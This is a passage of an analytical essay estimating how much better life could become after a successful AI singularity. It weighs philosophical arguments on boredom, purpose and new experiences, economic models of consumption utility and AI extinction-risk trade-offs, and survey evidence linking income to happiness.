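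Bostrom's better evidence comes from comparing people of different ability. He thinks that people with a gift for music are at least as eager to improve as those without one, and guesses that this would still be true if they were in solitary confinement for life, with instruments but no audience to reward them. Gains in ability don't seem to lose value as a person's ability grows, unlike an extra $100, which means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He argues that it would be odd if these gains suddenly lost their value at the upper edge of the present human range.

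He admits that the evidence is anecdotal, and a footnote adds that people may instead become good at music because they were unusually keen to begin with. Eagerness is also different from well-being, since a gifted violinist might practise all day out of unhappiness with how she sounds.

The size of k depends on how quickly the returns fall, if they fall at all. Suppose present capacities give a life worth 1, and technology increases those capacities about a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings.

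- If well-being rises in proportion to capacity, k is about 1,000.
- If each doubling adds 1, k is 11.
- If the first doubling adds 1 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, k stays below 3 however many doublings there are.

We can't tell from musicians' behaviour which of these is closest. Bostrom writes in another footnote that it would be hard to know whether the returns are constant, falling or rising, though later in the essay he says they appear to rise for many mental faculties.

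Relationships may matter more than any of this, since they are what many people value most. Ending loneliness would transform some lives, and friendships could last for centuries. For someone who already has close friends and a loving family, the gain would have to come from deeper relationships. People could become less afraid of each other, or brain interfaces might let them share a thought without putting it into words. These would be real improvements, but it is hard to see how they could make a happy marriage a hundred times better.

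### New kinds of experience

Young children find it hard to see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Bostrom suggests that we may all be in their position with respect to emotions that our brains can't yet produce. In the posthuman essay he compares the ways of living open to beings with human capacities with the far larger range open to posthumans:

1. Human capacities allow only a tiny part of all the possible ways of living and feeling.
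2. We have no reason to think that this part happens to include the best ones.
3. So the best ones are probably somewhere else.

He illustrates this with a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and tells the others that such a vast land probably contains enormously valuable resources.

It is plausible that better lives exist, but how much better they are depends on how value is spread over the possibilities. Perhaps it follows a bell curve, as people's heights do. The best of a thousand ways of living picked at random would then be about 3.2 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread) above the average, and the best of a billion about 6.1. A million times as many possibilities would less than double the distance from the average. Or perhaps value is spread more like wealth, so that each time the level of value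 doubles, lives at least that good become a quarter as common. The best of a billion would then typically be a thousand times as good as the best of a thousand. The number of possible ways of living doesn't tell us which pattern is right. Nobody knows the scale of the space of possible modes of being, and Bostrom's diagram of it in an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, carries the note "not drawn to scale".

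A larger space of possible experiences also contains worse ones. A mind that can feel new joys can probably feel new torments too. This risk matters less if people can explore carefully and turn back.

Humans may also not value everything that possible minds could experience. A new state of consciousness could be extremely rich and still give us no reason to want it. Bostrom expects that we would recognise some new states as extremely valuable once we had experienced them. If he is right, k could be very large, but otherwise the new experiences would add little except variety.

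The letter makes the largest claim, that the reader's best moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the real sun. A utopia of good health and long holidays is easy to believe in, but it gives a small k. If utopia is beyond all imagination, k could be any number, so nobody can check it.

### Boredom

The best-known argument that a very long life would go wrong is "The Makropulos Case" (1973) by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The title comes from a play about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. At 342 she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, a paper on Williams's essay, quotes his view that immortality would be "intolerable" even though death is reasonably regarded as an evil.

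Williams's argument depends on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a novel or see your daughter grow up. They don't include desires that are conditional on being alive, such as wanting to eat tomorrow. *Should I Choose to Never Die?* explains that Williams thinks facts about human desire and happiness lead to a predicament. If Elina's character stays the same, she eventually satisfies or loses all her categorical desires, and nothing new can matter to her. If her character changes enough to supply new ones, it is no longer clear why she should look forward to that future as her own.

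In the summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objects that this argument applies just as much to a very long life as to an endless one, so it isn't really about immortality. That makes it more relevant here, since 342 years is less than a quarter of the 1,400 years Bostrom expects people to live after a singularity.

Elina is a poor test case, however, because she is the only person with such a long life and so outlives everyone she loves. Other philosophers reply that whether someone ends up bored depends on their psychology. John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that people use up, such as climbing a mountain once to prove they can, from ones they can enjoy again after a suitable break, such as good food, music, sex and prayer. Centuries of the second kind might be pleasant even without a new ambition.

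Crawford imagines people using technology to reset parts of their memory so they can hear a favourite piece of music as if for the first time. If that fails, he thinks, people might choose to die contented after a few aeons. Bostrom likewise says that being able to live for a very long time is compatible with being able to stop living.

Whether people can choose to stop living greatly affects k. Suppose a year of present life is worth 1 and a year after the singularity is worth 10 until boredom sets in at 300 years. Someone who stops then has an average k of 10. If they live on at the neutral point until 1,400, their average k falls to about 2.1. If those later years are miserable, at −3 each, the total is 3,000 − 3,300 = −300, and the whole life is worse than nothing. So boredom mainly limits how long a very good life can last, and it makes k negative only for people who can't change, leave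 or forget.

### Fun Theory

In a series of essays from 2008 and 2009 called Fun Theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, asks how much fun there is to be had and whether we would run out of it. He argues that learning is fun but also uses fun up, because nobody can have the same insight twice. A cleverer mind uses it up faster, since it sees sooner that a new puzzle is really one it has already solved. But it can also understand puzzles that a simpler mind can't. Yudkowsky thinks the second effect is stronger. He thinks people have far more kinds of fun available to them than chimpanzees do, many more than the difference in brain size would suggest.

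He is less confident that life could keep getting better for ever. People get used to improvements, so a life might need to keep improving to stay enjoyable. If a mind needed 3 per cent more resources every year for this, it would need about 10⁵⁰ times its original resources in less than 4,000 years, and 10⁵⁰ is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Crawford rejects the idea of a finished, unchanging utopia and would judge a society's health by its rate of improvement, which raises a similar problem. That rate can stay high for a long time, but not for a million years if each step needs proportionally more resources than the last.

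A hedonist can object that Yudkowsky takes boredom too seriously. Evolution gave us boredom, and a technology that could redesign the brain could turn it off. Yudkowsky resists this because he doesn't want a future of people enjoying the same moment over and over. That is a judgement about what makes a life good, and someone who disagrees has no need for endless novelty. Others may find his picture of rising challenge tiring, and a gardener who is happy with the same roses every summer doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

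So on his view k can be large, but keeping it large gets steadily harder. A hedonist would say that boredom needn't lower k at all.

### Useful work and purpose

People could also lose the sense that anyone needs them. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what the point of human existence would be in a "solved world", where machines can do everything that needs doing. His website illustrates the question with a greyhound that finally catches the mechanical lure and has no plans for it.

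The problem the book describes goes beyond the loss of jobs. Someone with no job might still exercise to stay fit, study to understand the world and bring up children. In a solved world, a pill could keep them fit, a device could give them the knowledge, and a machine might raise their children better than they could. Almost everything people do to get something else would become unnecessary.

Bostrom presents his argument as a week of fictional lectures and leaves several questions open, but he offers a layered defence of life in such a world. People could feel wonderful, occupy their minds with things that deserve attention, such as beauty and truth, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would remain real because they involve particular people. For example, if your grandmother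 wanted you to keep up a family tradition, a robot couldn't do it for you.

Amodei gives a simpler answer, which is that few people are the best in the world at anything and most don't seem to mind. He enjoys trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, though someone else is much better at it. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on very difficult projects. This is sensible, but a mediocre nurse today is useful to her patients, and she may care about that far more than about being the best. Amodei agrees that people may get meaning from the economic value they produce. He expects them to do without that source of meaning, as he does when he plays video games, but video games take up only part of his life.

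Yudkowsky thinks that better technology should replace dull work with more interesting work and keep life challenging. He compares life to a video game, which nobody would improve by making it so easy that the player wins at once. Bostrom similarly suggests in the posthuman essay that people who find old challenges too easy could take on harder ones. He also argues that a new ability, like health, is valuable however a person got it, unlike an Olympic medal. This argument works for abilities but not for achievement, which is also part of a good life, because the value of an achievement, like that of a medal, depends on how a person won it.

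The objection changes if people can redesign their own feelings. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* points out that people already describe drug trips and mystical visions as the most meaningful experiences of their lives, so a utopia could easily supply the feeling of meaning. The danger is then that people would mistakenly feel full of purpose. The review compares this with wireheading, directly stimulating the brain's reward system, and says some people will regard it as cheating and demand something better. Bostrom's artificial purposes are partly an attempt to satisfy them. A critic can still say that a golfer's purpose is real only within a game, and that a whole life of games lacks something a nurse's life has.

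How much this lowers k depends on the theory of well-being. Under hedonism, it doesn't lower k as long as people feel good. On a list theory with pleasure, friendship and achievement, suppose that each starts at 1, that the first two rise to 10 and that achievement falls to zero. If well-being is the sum of the three, it rises from 3 to 20 and k is still 6.7. If it is their product, k is zero, however much pleasure and friendship rise. But if achievement falls only by half, the product goes from 1 to 50 and k is 50. So a lot depends on whether any real achievement would remain. It probably would, if only because people would still set themselves difficult tasks and care whether they succeed.

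Some people could be worse off. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he stay human. Becoming posthuman might improve his health and mind but still be bad for him overall. His k for that life would be below 1, though it would be negative only if breaking his commitment left him with a life not worth living. Most people's commitments are easier to keep, and Bostrom thinks people would often keep them better with more time and ability.

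### Joy without suffering

The last common objection is that people can't enjoy good things without bad ones to compare them with. Food tastes better after a long walk, and someone who has been ill may be delighted just to feel normal.

Bostrom's answer uses an idea he credits to the philosopher David Pearce. Pain and pleasure guide us because some things feel worse than others. "Gradients of pleasure" could also guide us if a mistake felt slightly less wonderful than a success. A mind whose feelings ranged from +5 to +15 would have as much contrast as one whose feelings ranged from −5 to +5, but it would never suffer. In *Letter from Utopia*, the letter's writer considers a snowman melting in spring a tragedy.

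This might not work for every kind of joy. Relief needs something to be relieved from, and perhaps the pleasure of reconciliation needs a real quarrel. But even if contrast requires some ordinary or bad hours, it needn't require many. In the earlier example of a person whose best hours are worth 20 and whose average hour today is worth 1.19, k falls from about 17 to 13 if a quarter of their hours have to remain ordinary. If that quarter has to be painful, at −5 an hour, k falls to between 11 and 12.

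Contrast would remove the gain entirely only if feelings depended solely on the difference from what a person is used to. Every life would then feel about the same on average in the long run. People adapt to much of what happens to them, but years of severe depression or chronic pain feel worse on average than ordinary years, so adaptation can't be complete.

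## What economic models imply about the gain from vast wealth

A successful singularity would probably make people much richer, and economists already have a standard method for converting that part of the gain into well-being. The method gives surprisingly small values of k. On common assumptions, even infinite wealth would make a year of life in a rich country only about 1.2 times as good as it is now.

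The method needs a curve that relates well-being to consumption. It also needs a price for a year of life, which sets the zero point of the well-being scale.

### The curve

Consumption is the value of the goods and services a person uses in a year. An extra $1,000 usually does more for a cleaner than for a banker, so well-being rises steeply with consumption at first and then more slowly. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. A utility function is a formula that assigns a well-being number to each level of consumption.

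Economists usually use constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) utility. Its main parameter, gamma (γ), sets how fast the utility curve flattens as consumption rises. Each time consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. Gamma also measures how unwilling someone is to take risks with their consumption. Someone with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a gamble with an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. Someone with a γ of 2 would refuse an even chance of doubling their consumption if the other outcome was losing more than a third of it.

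If present consumption is 1, the well-being from consuming C times as much is

u(C) = ū + ln C when γ = 1 ("log utility"), and

u(C) = ū + C^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ) otherwise.

The constant ū raises or lowers the whole curve. It doesn't affect choices about money, because it cancels out when we compare two levels of consumption. But k is a ratio, so it depends on ū, just as it depended on the neutral point of the survey scales.

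### The price of a year of life

Economists find the constant by looking at how people trade money against the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death in return for $1,000 more pay. Together they receive $10 million, and on average the extra risk kills one of them. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from about the same figure for the United States, $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is about six.

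A year can be worth more to a person than everything they consume in it, because v measures the year's value in terms of the last dollar spent, which buys little. The first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, which are worth far more than they cost.

Now give death a value of 0. At present consumption, an extra unit of consumption adds well-being at a rate of 1, so the well-being in a year of present life is simply v. Dividing u(C) by v gives

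k = 1 + ln C ÷ v when γ = 1, and

k = 1 + (1 − C^(1−γ)) ÷ (v(γ − 1)) otherwise.

When γ is above 1, the term with C in it shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so k can never exceed 1 + 1 ÷ (v(γ − 1)). The table uses v = 6.

| γ | k at twice the consumption | k at 50 times | k at a million times | Highest possible k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.13 | 2.24 | 35.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.65 | 3.30 | no limit |
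| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

With log utility, consumption must rise about 400-fold to make life twice as good, and about 3 × 10²³-fold to make it ten times as good. With a γ of 2, fifty times the consumption gives 98 per cent of the gain that infinite consumption would. Jones doesn't calculate k himself, but these values follow from his assumptions.

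The gains are small because v is large. If a year of life is already worth six times what a person spends in it, even a large increase in spending adds only modestly to the total.

A smaller v would give a larger k. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2023) finds that a similar value-of-life factor has averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960. With a v of 3 and log utility, fifty times the consumption gives a k of 2.3. As with the survey answers, v may also include reasons for staying alive that don't make the year itself any better, and removing those would lower v further. It could hardly fall below 1, though, since people value a year of life at least as much as what they consume in it. Even with a v of 1, k could not exceed 2 if γ is 2.

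Poorer people could gain more. Jones says that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries. With log utility, someone living at the standard of those countries has a well-being of about 2.1, compared with 6 for the average American. If both ended up with 50 times what Americans consume now, k would be 4.7 for the poorer person and 1.65 for the American.

### A one-in-three chance of extinction

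Jones asks how much extinction risk such gains would justify. In his simpler model, people can run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. They choose in advance how long to run it, and then either all the growth or the extinction happens at once.

Running the AI for one more year adds 10 per cent to consumption in every future year. It also adds a 1 per cent risk of losing those years, each of which is worth v times its consumption. Running it for longer is therefore worthwhile as long as 0.01 × v is less than 0.10, or until v reaches 10. The value of v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from another dollar.

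- With log utility, v reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times as high. This takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three.
- With a γ of 2, it reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57 per cent. This takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 per cent risk.
- With a γ of 3, consumption rises by 27 per cent, over 2.4 years, with a 2 per cent risk.

The one-in-three gamble is worth taking on these numbers, because life would be 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67, times as good, and a two-thirds chance of that is worth slightly more than the present for certain. The result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance per year of killing everyone, the stopping point for v is 5. Americans' v is already above that, so they shouldn't run the AI at all.

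Jones's second model is more realistic. People either adopt the AI permanently or never use it, and the extinction risk comes once, at the start. Without the AI, consumption still grows by 2 per cent a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk that a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
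|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a γ of 2, Jones's model justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent in exchange for immediate infinite consumption. If life would otherwise stay as it is, a k of 7/6 would justify twice that risk, 14.3 per cent (1 − 6/7). The acceptable risk is lower in Jones's model because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain.

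With a γ of 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and says his reaction fits with the many economic studies that use a γ above 1. The objection is reasonable, but it means he prefers a curve with a ceiling partly because he dislikes what follows without one.

### Why longer lives change the answer

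Halving the death rate has a far larger effect than infinite wealth when γ is 2 or 3. In Jones's example, the death rate falls from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how many years people live. The value of extra years doesn't level off as the value of extra consumption does.

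We can separate this effect from k. Jones discounts future well-being by 1 per cent a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A constant stream of well-being is then worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25 per cent risk. Almost all of the 26.5 per cent in the bottom row therefore comes from longer lives rather than better years.

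In his slides, Jones (2025) puts it more plainly, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". The idea predates the debate about AI. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* traces it through his earlier work, including a 2007 paper with Robert Hall on why health spending rises. As people get richer, more consumption on any given day adds little, so they prefer to spend on living longer. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) concludes that a rich society may therefore do best to accept slower growth for the sake of safety.

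The number of people can matter as much as the length of their lives. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 52 per cent if AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. It falls to 8 per cent in a version where each additional person adds less value than the last. Neither assumption affects how good a year is for the person living it.

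Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, a view that would lower all of these limits. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones avoids the question of k by valuing only present lives. He calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI.

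### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious conclusions with a similar curve. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year with the growth that might follow if AI took over the economy, and ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the limits are:

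- any risk short of certainty when γ is 0.7;
- 45 per cent when γ is 1;
- 0.28 per cent when γ is 1.5;
- about 0.001 per cent when γ is 2.

Their text gives the third limit as 0.0028 per cent, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent. They also consider a takeover that is certain to end in extinction after a delay. The planner would accept this in return for 42 years of rapid growth if γ is 1, but would require 196 years if γ is 1.5.

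These limits are far below Jones's mostly because of where the zero is set, and the curvature can't explain the difference. Jones sets the zero using the price people put on their lives. Growiec and Prettner set it at subsistence, the level of consumption below which people die, and their results are consistent only with people now consuming about 47,000 times that much. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year. At a γ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with $250,000 in Jones's paper. If we keep Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but set v at 6, the limit rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

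So their results are weak evidence about k, though not necessarily wrong about extinction. They point out that a curve for one person's saving may not describe how much risk humanity should take. People may have good reason to fear extinction more than an equal risk to themselves, because an ordinary disaster leaves survivors who can have children. Growiec and Prettner call the subject "uncharted territory".

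### Can the curve stretch that far?

Economists estimate γ from ordinary choices, such as how people save, invest and respond to changes in pay. harsimony puts the measured value at around 1.5, and Growiec and Prettner consider values from 0.7 to 2 to cover the reasonable estimates. But these choices involve changes like a 10 per cent raise or a bad year on the stock market, and nobody has made such choices with a million times their income.

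Small errors in γ matter much more when the rise in consumption is very large. For a 10 per cent rise, k is 1.016 whether γ is 0.9, 1 or 1.1. For a millionfold rise, which would take a little over 50 years at 30 per cent growth, k is 6.0, 3.3 or 2.2 respectively. As consumption rises without limit, so does k if γ is 0.9 or 1, but if γ is 1.1, k levels off at 2.7. No study of household saving could be precise enough to show which of these values of γ is right.

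The curve also gives implausible results at low levels of consumption. With a v of 6 and a γ of 2, well-being falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less. Amodei's figure for annual output per head in sub-Saharan Africa was about $2,000, and the formula implies that people who consume that little would be better off dead. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries narrows the gap between $2,000 and $5,700, but probably doesn't close it.

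An economist could answer that the formula only has to work near the incomes it was fitted to, and that poorer people need a different constant. This is a fair defence of using the formula for ordinary policy, but not for a singularity, because a formula that fails when we divide consumption by 20 may well fail when we multiply it by a million.

Using a single value of γ for everything raises a further problem. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell notes that people seem to have a high γ when they avoid risky investments but a low one when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer. Economists have several explanations, and Trammell's is that people expect new things to buy.

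### New goods

He asks us to imagine a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists would find that each additional horse adds less to well-being, and that total well-being approaches a ceiling. They might conclude that their grandchildren could never be much better off. Yet an ordinary person in a rich country today seems better off than an ordinary member of that society could be with any number of horses.

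In Trammell's model, each kind of good adds separately to well-being, up to its own ceiling. Suppose there are ten kinds, each with a γ of 2, and v is 6, as before. Infinite amounts of all ten would give a k of only 1.17. Now suppose that inventors add 90 equally valuable kinds and that consumption rises tenfold. People then have as much of each of the hundred kinds as they had of each of the original ten, so their well-being is ten times as high, which is a k of 10.

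Economists have long known that new goods matter. Romer (1994), in *New goods and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, argues that models without them substantially underestimate the harm done by trade barriers. One common way to account for new goods is to measure prices better. To value a smartphone, we can ask how much extra income a person would need to be equally well off without one, and count that amount as extra consumption. Surveys can be used to value free software in the same way. Jaravel (2024), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, proposes a way to measure real consumption when people's spending patterns change with income.

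These methods work for many goods, but Trammell objects that sometimes no amount of extra income would make up for a missing good. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection. Antibiotics would probably have saved him, but they didn't exist yet. Even when some amount of income would be enough, we still need a curve relating money to well-being.

Another reply is that new goods mostly replace old ones. Many growth models treat goods as close substitutes, so enough old goods can make up for a lack of new ones. Trammell agrees that this is true of some products, such as a loaf of bread twice as big. The remaining disagreement is about how many inventions resemble the larger loaf rather than antibiotics.

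His model may also overstate the gain from having more kinds of goods. In it, a hundred kinds can add ten times as much well-being as ten, but a day still has about 16 waking hours, and someone who spends an evening at a concert can't also spend it playing a new game. This limit doesn't apply to medicine and a few other goods, which improve all of a person's hours. For most entertainment, a tenfold gain would require each hour to be far better, and more choice might not achieve that.

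New goods also make it unclear what "fifty times the consumption" means. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their income on music, so measured growth falls towards 1 per cent. Compared with a world without the quartet, people have just as much food, and music too, but measured GDP ends up lower. Two futures with the same growth figures could therefore have very different values of k.

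### An estimate without the curve

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure progress without assuming a fixed curve. The value of a statistical life is the number of dollars that people would trade for their remaining years. Interest rates help to show how much a dollar is worth to people at different dates. Combining the two gives, roughly,

growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life − interest rate + rate of pure time preference.

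For example, if these were 5, 4 and 1 per cent a year, lifetime well-being would grow by 2 per cent a year, or almost fivefold in 80 years.

Trammell and Jones find that lifetime well-being in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual fixed curves give roughly a doubling. Some of the increase comes from living longer, so the gain per year must be smaller. Still, this is the best support in economics for the idea that k could be several times larger than the standard formula allows.

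However, the estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones use the rate on short-term government debt. If the correct rate were 4 percentage points higher, their method would imply that lifetime well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Shares have historically out-earned government debt by more than that, so the choice of rate matters. A large fall is hard to believe, given the medicines and comforts gained since then, but the method alone can't rule it out.

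### Changed minds

All of Jones's calculations assume that people's minds stay the same as they get richer, so they leave out much of what might make life after a singularity so good, including better moods, greater capacities and new kinds of experience. Suppose a treatment for low mood added 6 to a person's well-being at every level of consumption. Their k would be 2 without any extra consumption. Under log utility, they would otherwise need 400 times as much consumption to reach that k.

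harsimony suggests letting AI change parts of the utility function, but adds that economists aren't usually supposed to do this. They have a good reason. They infer utility from people's choices, and if a person's tastes change, the old choices and the new ones no longer share a scale. One reply is to treat the change as something the person would pay for. If someone would give up half their income to be rid of depression, the cure is worth at least as much to them as that half. This works for a condition that people have lived both with and without. It doesn't work for an emotion that nobody has felt.

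Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* offers another way around the problem by letting the relationship between spending and well-being change from year to year. Interest rates then link the years, because people who save compare a dollar now with a dollar later. But savers can only account for changes they expect. Someone saving in 1940 could not account for pleasures nobody had yet imagined, just as someone saving today can't account for the pleasures of a mind unlike their own.

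## What reported happiness and the intensity of experience suggest

Economists infer well-being from what people will pay, while survey researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives or how they feel at a given moment. Reported well-being rises slowly with income, and some gains fade as people get used to them, which suggests a small k. Research on the most intense pleasures and pains suggests a larger k, because the usual scales may compress enormous differences into their last few points.

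### Income and satisfaction

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin claimed that raising a country's average income doesn't raise its average well-being. This is called the Easterlin paradox, because richer people within a country do tend to say they are happier. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours. If so, a pay rise would make one person happier, but growth that made everyone richer at once, as a singularity might, would not make people happier overall.

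Newer data make this hard to believe. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, used polls from 155 countries with over 95 per cent of the world's population. People placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Richer countries have much higher average scores than poor ones, which we would not expect if people only compared themselves with their compatriots. Each doubling of income per head goes with roughly the same gain, and the gains show no sign of stopping once people's basic needs are met. If anything, the gain per doubling is larger among countries above $15,000 a head.

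The ladder answers rise by 0.33 standard deviations for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. Answers about life satisfaction, from 86 countries, rise by 0.44. One standard deviation is roughly two points on the 0 to 10 scale, judging by the two axes of the graphs. A doubling of income is 0.69 log units, so it is associated with a rise of about 0.46 points on the ladder (0.33 × 2 × 0.69). Lifting a 6 to a 10 would therefore take nearly nine doublings, or about 430 times the income. If income grew by 10 per cent a year, that would take 64 years.

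If the neutral point is 2, going from 6 to 10 doubles the distance above neutral, so k is 2. Under log utility, reaching the same k took about 400 times the consumption, so two very different methods nearly agree. The agreement is partly luck, because with a neutral point of 5 the same rise would give a k of 5.

Rich countries also have better hospitals and more honest courts, so the slope probably overstates the effect of money alone. This matters less here than in a study of pay, because a successful singularity should improve hospitals and courts too.

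### Income and feelings

Satisfaction with life is a judgement, but a hedonist cares about how people feel. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) measured feelings as they happened. When prompted by their phones at random moments, 33,391 employed American adults answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across more than 1.7 million reports, reported feelings improved steadily with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost the same above $80,000 a year as below it.

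But the slope is very shallow. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed the same data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) and found that median happiness was only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Those incomes are about four doublings apart, so each doubling goes with about 0.12 points on a 0 to 10 scale. The table shows how far income would have to rise to raise a score from 6 to 10 if each slope continued to the top.

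| Evidence | Points per doubling of income | Doublings from 6 to 10 | Income multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, ladder | 0.46 | 8.7 | 430 |
| Countries, life satisfaction | 0.61 | 6.6 | 94 |
| Countries above $15,000 a head, ladder | 0.93 | 4.3 | 20 |
| Americans, feelings at the moment | 0.12 | 32.5 | 6 billion |

For a household with an income of $50,000, the last row means about $300 trillion a year, which is more than the whole world produces. This suggests that more money of the kind people have now would not make an ordinary hour feel wonderful, though the figure is not a forecast.

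The k for a smaller rise is less hopeless. If 50 out of 100 is neutral and someone goes from 60 to 65 when their income is multiplied by 17, their net pleasure rises from 10 to 15, so k is 1.5. Even that may be too high, because *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American and German surveys that found no link between income and daily happiness.

Some things affect feelings more than income does. In an earlier American survey that Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed, having four times the income made about as much difference as a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. Killingsworth and colleagues also found that among the least happy 15 per cent of people, happiness rises with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. They suggest that money can't relieve the miseries that remain, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression.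 A cure for depression could help these people more than any rise in income.

Money may also make people feel better mainly by giving them more control over their lives. In Killingsworth's data, a sense of control statistically accounts for 74 per cent of the link between income and feelings. This is only a correlation, but if it is causal, people might gain little from machines that made them rich and also made all their decisions.

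The most optimistic evidence on money comes from the very rich. In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy groups, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. The happiness gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes. The wealthy were about 58 per cent of the way from the low-income score to the top of the scale. If a poor person starts at 6 out of 10, moving that far up takes them to 8.3, which gives a k of 1.6 with the neutral point at 2, or 3.3 with it at 5.

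These comparisons can't show that money made the wealthy people happy, since cheerful and energetic people may be more likely to get rich. The smaller group appears to be people psychologists recruited from the 1983 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans. According to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, each was worth over $125 million, and on average they were only "somewhat happier" than ordinary earners nearby. The study compares life satisfaction because nobody asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. It therefore supports a larger k for someone who thinks well-being is a person's judgement of their own life, but gives a hedonist little evidence.

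### Why a 10 hides what lies above it

The idea that happiness stops rising at $75,000 a year came from a 2010 paper by Kahneman and Deaton. The paper used a survey from 2008 and 2009 that asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt enjoyment during a lot of the previous day. Someone who had enjoyed most of the day and someone who had enjoyed every minute of it would both say yes.

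Killingsworth points out that in the two studies that found a plateau, over 70 per cent of responses from even the poorest group were already at the highest level of positive feeling. For richer groups the figure was well above 80 per cent, which left almost no room to record any improvement. On his continuous scale only 5.5 per cent of responses were at the top, and the plateau disappeared. Kahneman later accepted most of this explanation. In their joint paper, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers compare the yes-or-no questions to a dementia test, which can't distinguish a quick mind from an average one because nearly every healthy person passes.

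Stevenson and Wolfers give a small example of the same thing. In a 2007 American poll, all eight people with household incomes above $500,000 said they were "very happy". Their happiness may have differed a lot, and they could have become much happier still, but the survey had no answer that would show either.

A 0 to 10 scale would have the same problem after a singularity. If scores rise by 0.46 points with each doubling of income, they reach 10 at 430 times the starting income. Nobody can answer higher than 10, so the averages would then level off even if people's lives kept improving. The top of the ladder is also defined as "the best possible life for you", and people's idea of what is possible would change. Someone who says 8 today and 8 again in a world without disease might be describing two very different lives.

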